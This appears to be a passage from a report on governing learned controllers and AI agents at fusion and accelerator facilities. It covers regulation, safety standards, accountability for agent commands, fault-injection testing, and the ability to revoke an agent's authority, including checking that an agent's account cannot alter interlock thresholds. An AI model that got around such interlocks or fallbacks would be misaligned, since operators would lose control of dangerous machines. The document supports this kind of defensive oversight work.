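The law firm Orrick, in *NRC Proposed Fusion Rule Further Clarifies Path for Commercial Deployment* (2026), says the proposed rule focuses on radioactive materials rather than on the fusion machine as a complex engineered system. On that reading, a controller that repeatedly damaged the wall without releasing radiation would mainly concern the owner and its insurers. The regulator would be more concerned if a disruption could open the vessel and release tritium, the radioactive form of hydrogen that many designs use as fuel. An applicant's accident analysis should therefore include accidents the controller could cause. The NRC's proposal doesn't obviously require an interpretable controller, though Chen and colleagues may be right that opaque ones will face regulatory trouble.

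The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, expects the final federal rule in 2027. Power Magazine reports that state authorities will license most commercial fusion plants in the US. Tennessee became the first state with its own fusion rules in June 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations*, 2026) and had issued a commercial licence by September (Nuclear Newswire, *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy*, 2026). State officials may therefore make decisions about learned controllers, perhaps before the federal rule is final.

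ITER applies IEC 61508, a standard for safety equipment that covers software, to its machine protection. The standard grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4. A function that acts only occasionally must fail fewer than one in 10 times it is needed to meet level 1, and fewer than one in 100 to meet level 2. EXL-50U's disruption predictor missed about 18% of disruptions, so it would not reach even level 1 by itself.

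For level 2 and above, the standard's 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults and against software that reconfigures itself while running. These recommendations apply to safety functions, not ordinary control. A laboratory can therefore use a learned controller without certifying it to this standard if separate equipment handles protection. The laboratory still can't ignore the controller's failures, because each one may require that equipment to act. A 2024 technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, TR 5469, gives guidance on AI in safety functions but sets no requirements.

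### Who answers for a bad command

Under the workshop's approach, an agent acts through a named user's account, so staff can trace each command to a person. Fermilab would give every automated program an owner and have its system experts and operations department agree beforehand on what the program should do. Both arrangements are useful, but the person named in a log may have been unable to prevent the mistake.

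Suppose a visiting scientist approves a movement and the agent moves the wrong motor. If the approval prompt clearly named that motor, the scientist bears some of the responsibility. If the laboratory's database had the wrong name for it, whoever maintains the database should answer for the error. If a visitor should never have had access to the motor, the facility is at fault. If the log records only "approved by user", all the blame would fall on the scientist.

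Responsibility is clearest when an engineer approves a complete plan, because the engineer has seen every command in advance. It is least clear when a supervisor sets a goal and the AI issues thousands of commands to reach it. In that case, the people who accepted the test results, set the limits and decided to switch the system on should share responsibility, and the laboratory should name them before the system starts.

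Those names also have to stay current. Workshop attendees heard that some facilities lose 20% of their staff each year. At that rate, about half of the original owners would have left after three years. A program whose owner has left should lose its authority until someone takes it over.

Under the NRC's draft guidance, the applicant for a commercial fusion plant's licence must be the company or other legal entity with direct control over the radioactive material. A department within that entity can't hold the licence. A plant owner that bought a controller from an AI developer would presumably still be responsible for meeting the licence conditions.

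### Evidence for wider authority

The workshop participants wanted demonstrations that were reproducible and judged by scientists in the relevant field, and they wanted improvements of about tenfold. They cited Diamond Light Source in England, where the time needed for a mirror adjustment fell from a day to about 10 minutes. A tenfold gain is a sensible test of whether a tool is worth adopting, but it has little to do with safety. An agent that works faster can also make mistakes faster, so laboratories need separate evidence about how it fails.

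Matched comparisons would help with both questions. Accelerator operators could switch between a learned program and the existing method in random order over several months, and compare beam quality, trips and time lost. Tokamak operators could do the same with the two kinds of controller across similar discharges. Random order would avoid the weakness of the fixed-order comparison on EXL-50U.

Showing that failures are rare takes many trials. As a rough rule, n independent trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above 3/n with 95% confidence, so ruling out a rate above 1% would take 300 discharges without a failure. Those discharges also have to resemble the intended use. Testing at the end of other groups' discharges, as on DIII-D, would be a way to accumulate them with relatively little extra machine time.

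Waiting for faults to happen would take too long, so teams should also cause them deliberately. They could freeze a sensor, add a constant error to it, disable an actuator, delay a message or shut down the controller without warning. They would first decide what counts as a pass, then test in simulation, and then with a weak beam or low plasma current. Someone other than the developers should choose some of the faults, because developers tend to test for problems they have already thought of.

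The fallback needs testing too. Sulc and colleagues propose returning control automatically to conventional systems when software detects an anomaly, but a laboratory can't know how well that works until it has triggered the handover on a running machine. It should also try to change an interlock threshold from the agent's account and confirm that the attempt fails.

Finally, laboratories should publish every rejected command, manual stop, automatic fallback and trip, with the reason for each and the total hours of operation. The hours are needed because five interventions in 10 hours is a much higher rate than five in 10,000. The workshop report warns that trust can collapse after one prominent failure, and a public record would let people judge whether that failure was exceptional.

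A laboratory should also decide in advance which results would make it reduce a controller's authority. Taking control back is practical only if staff can still run the machine manually. The workshop participants considered the loss of manual skill the most serious structural risk and recommended regular drills. If operators can no longer pass these drills, the laboratory has delegated more than it can safely take back, however well the controller has performed.
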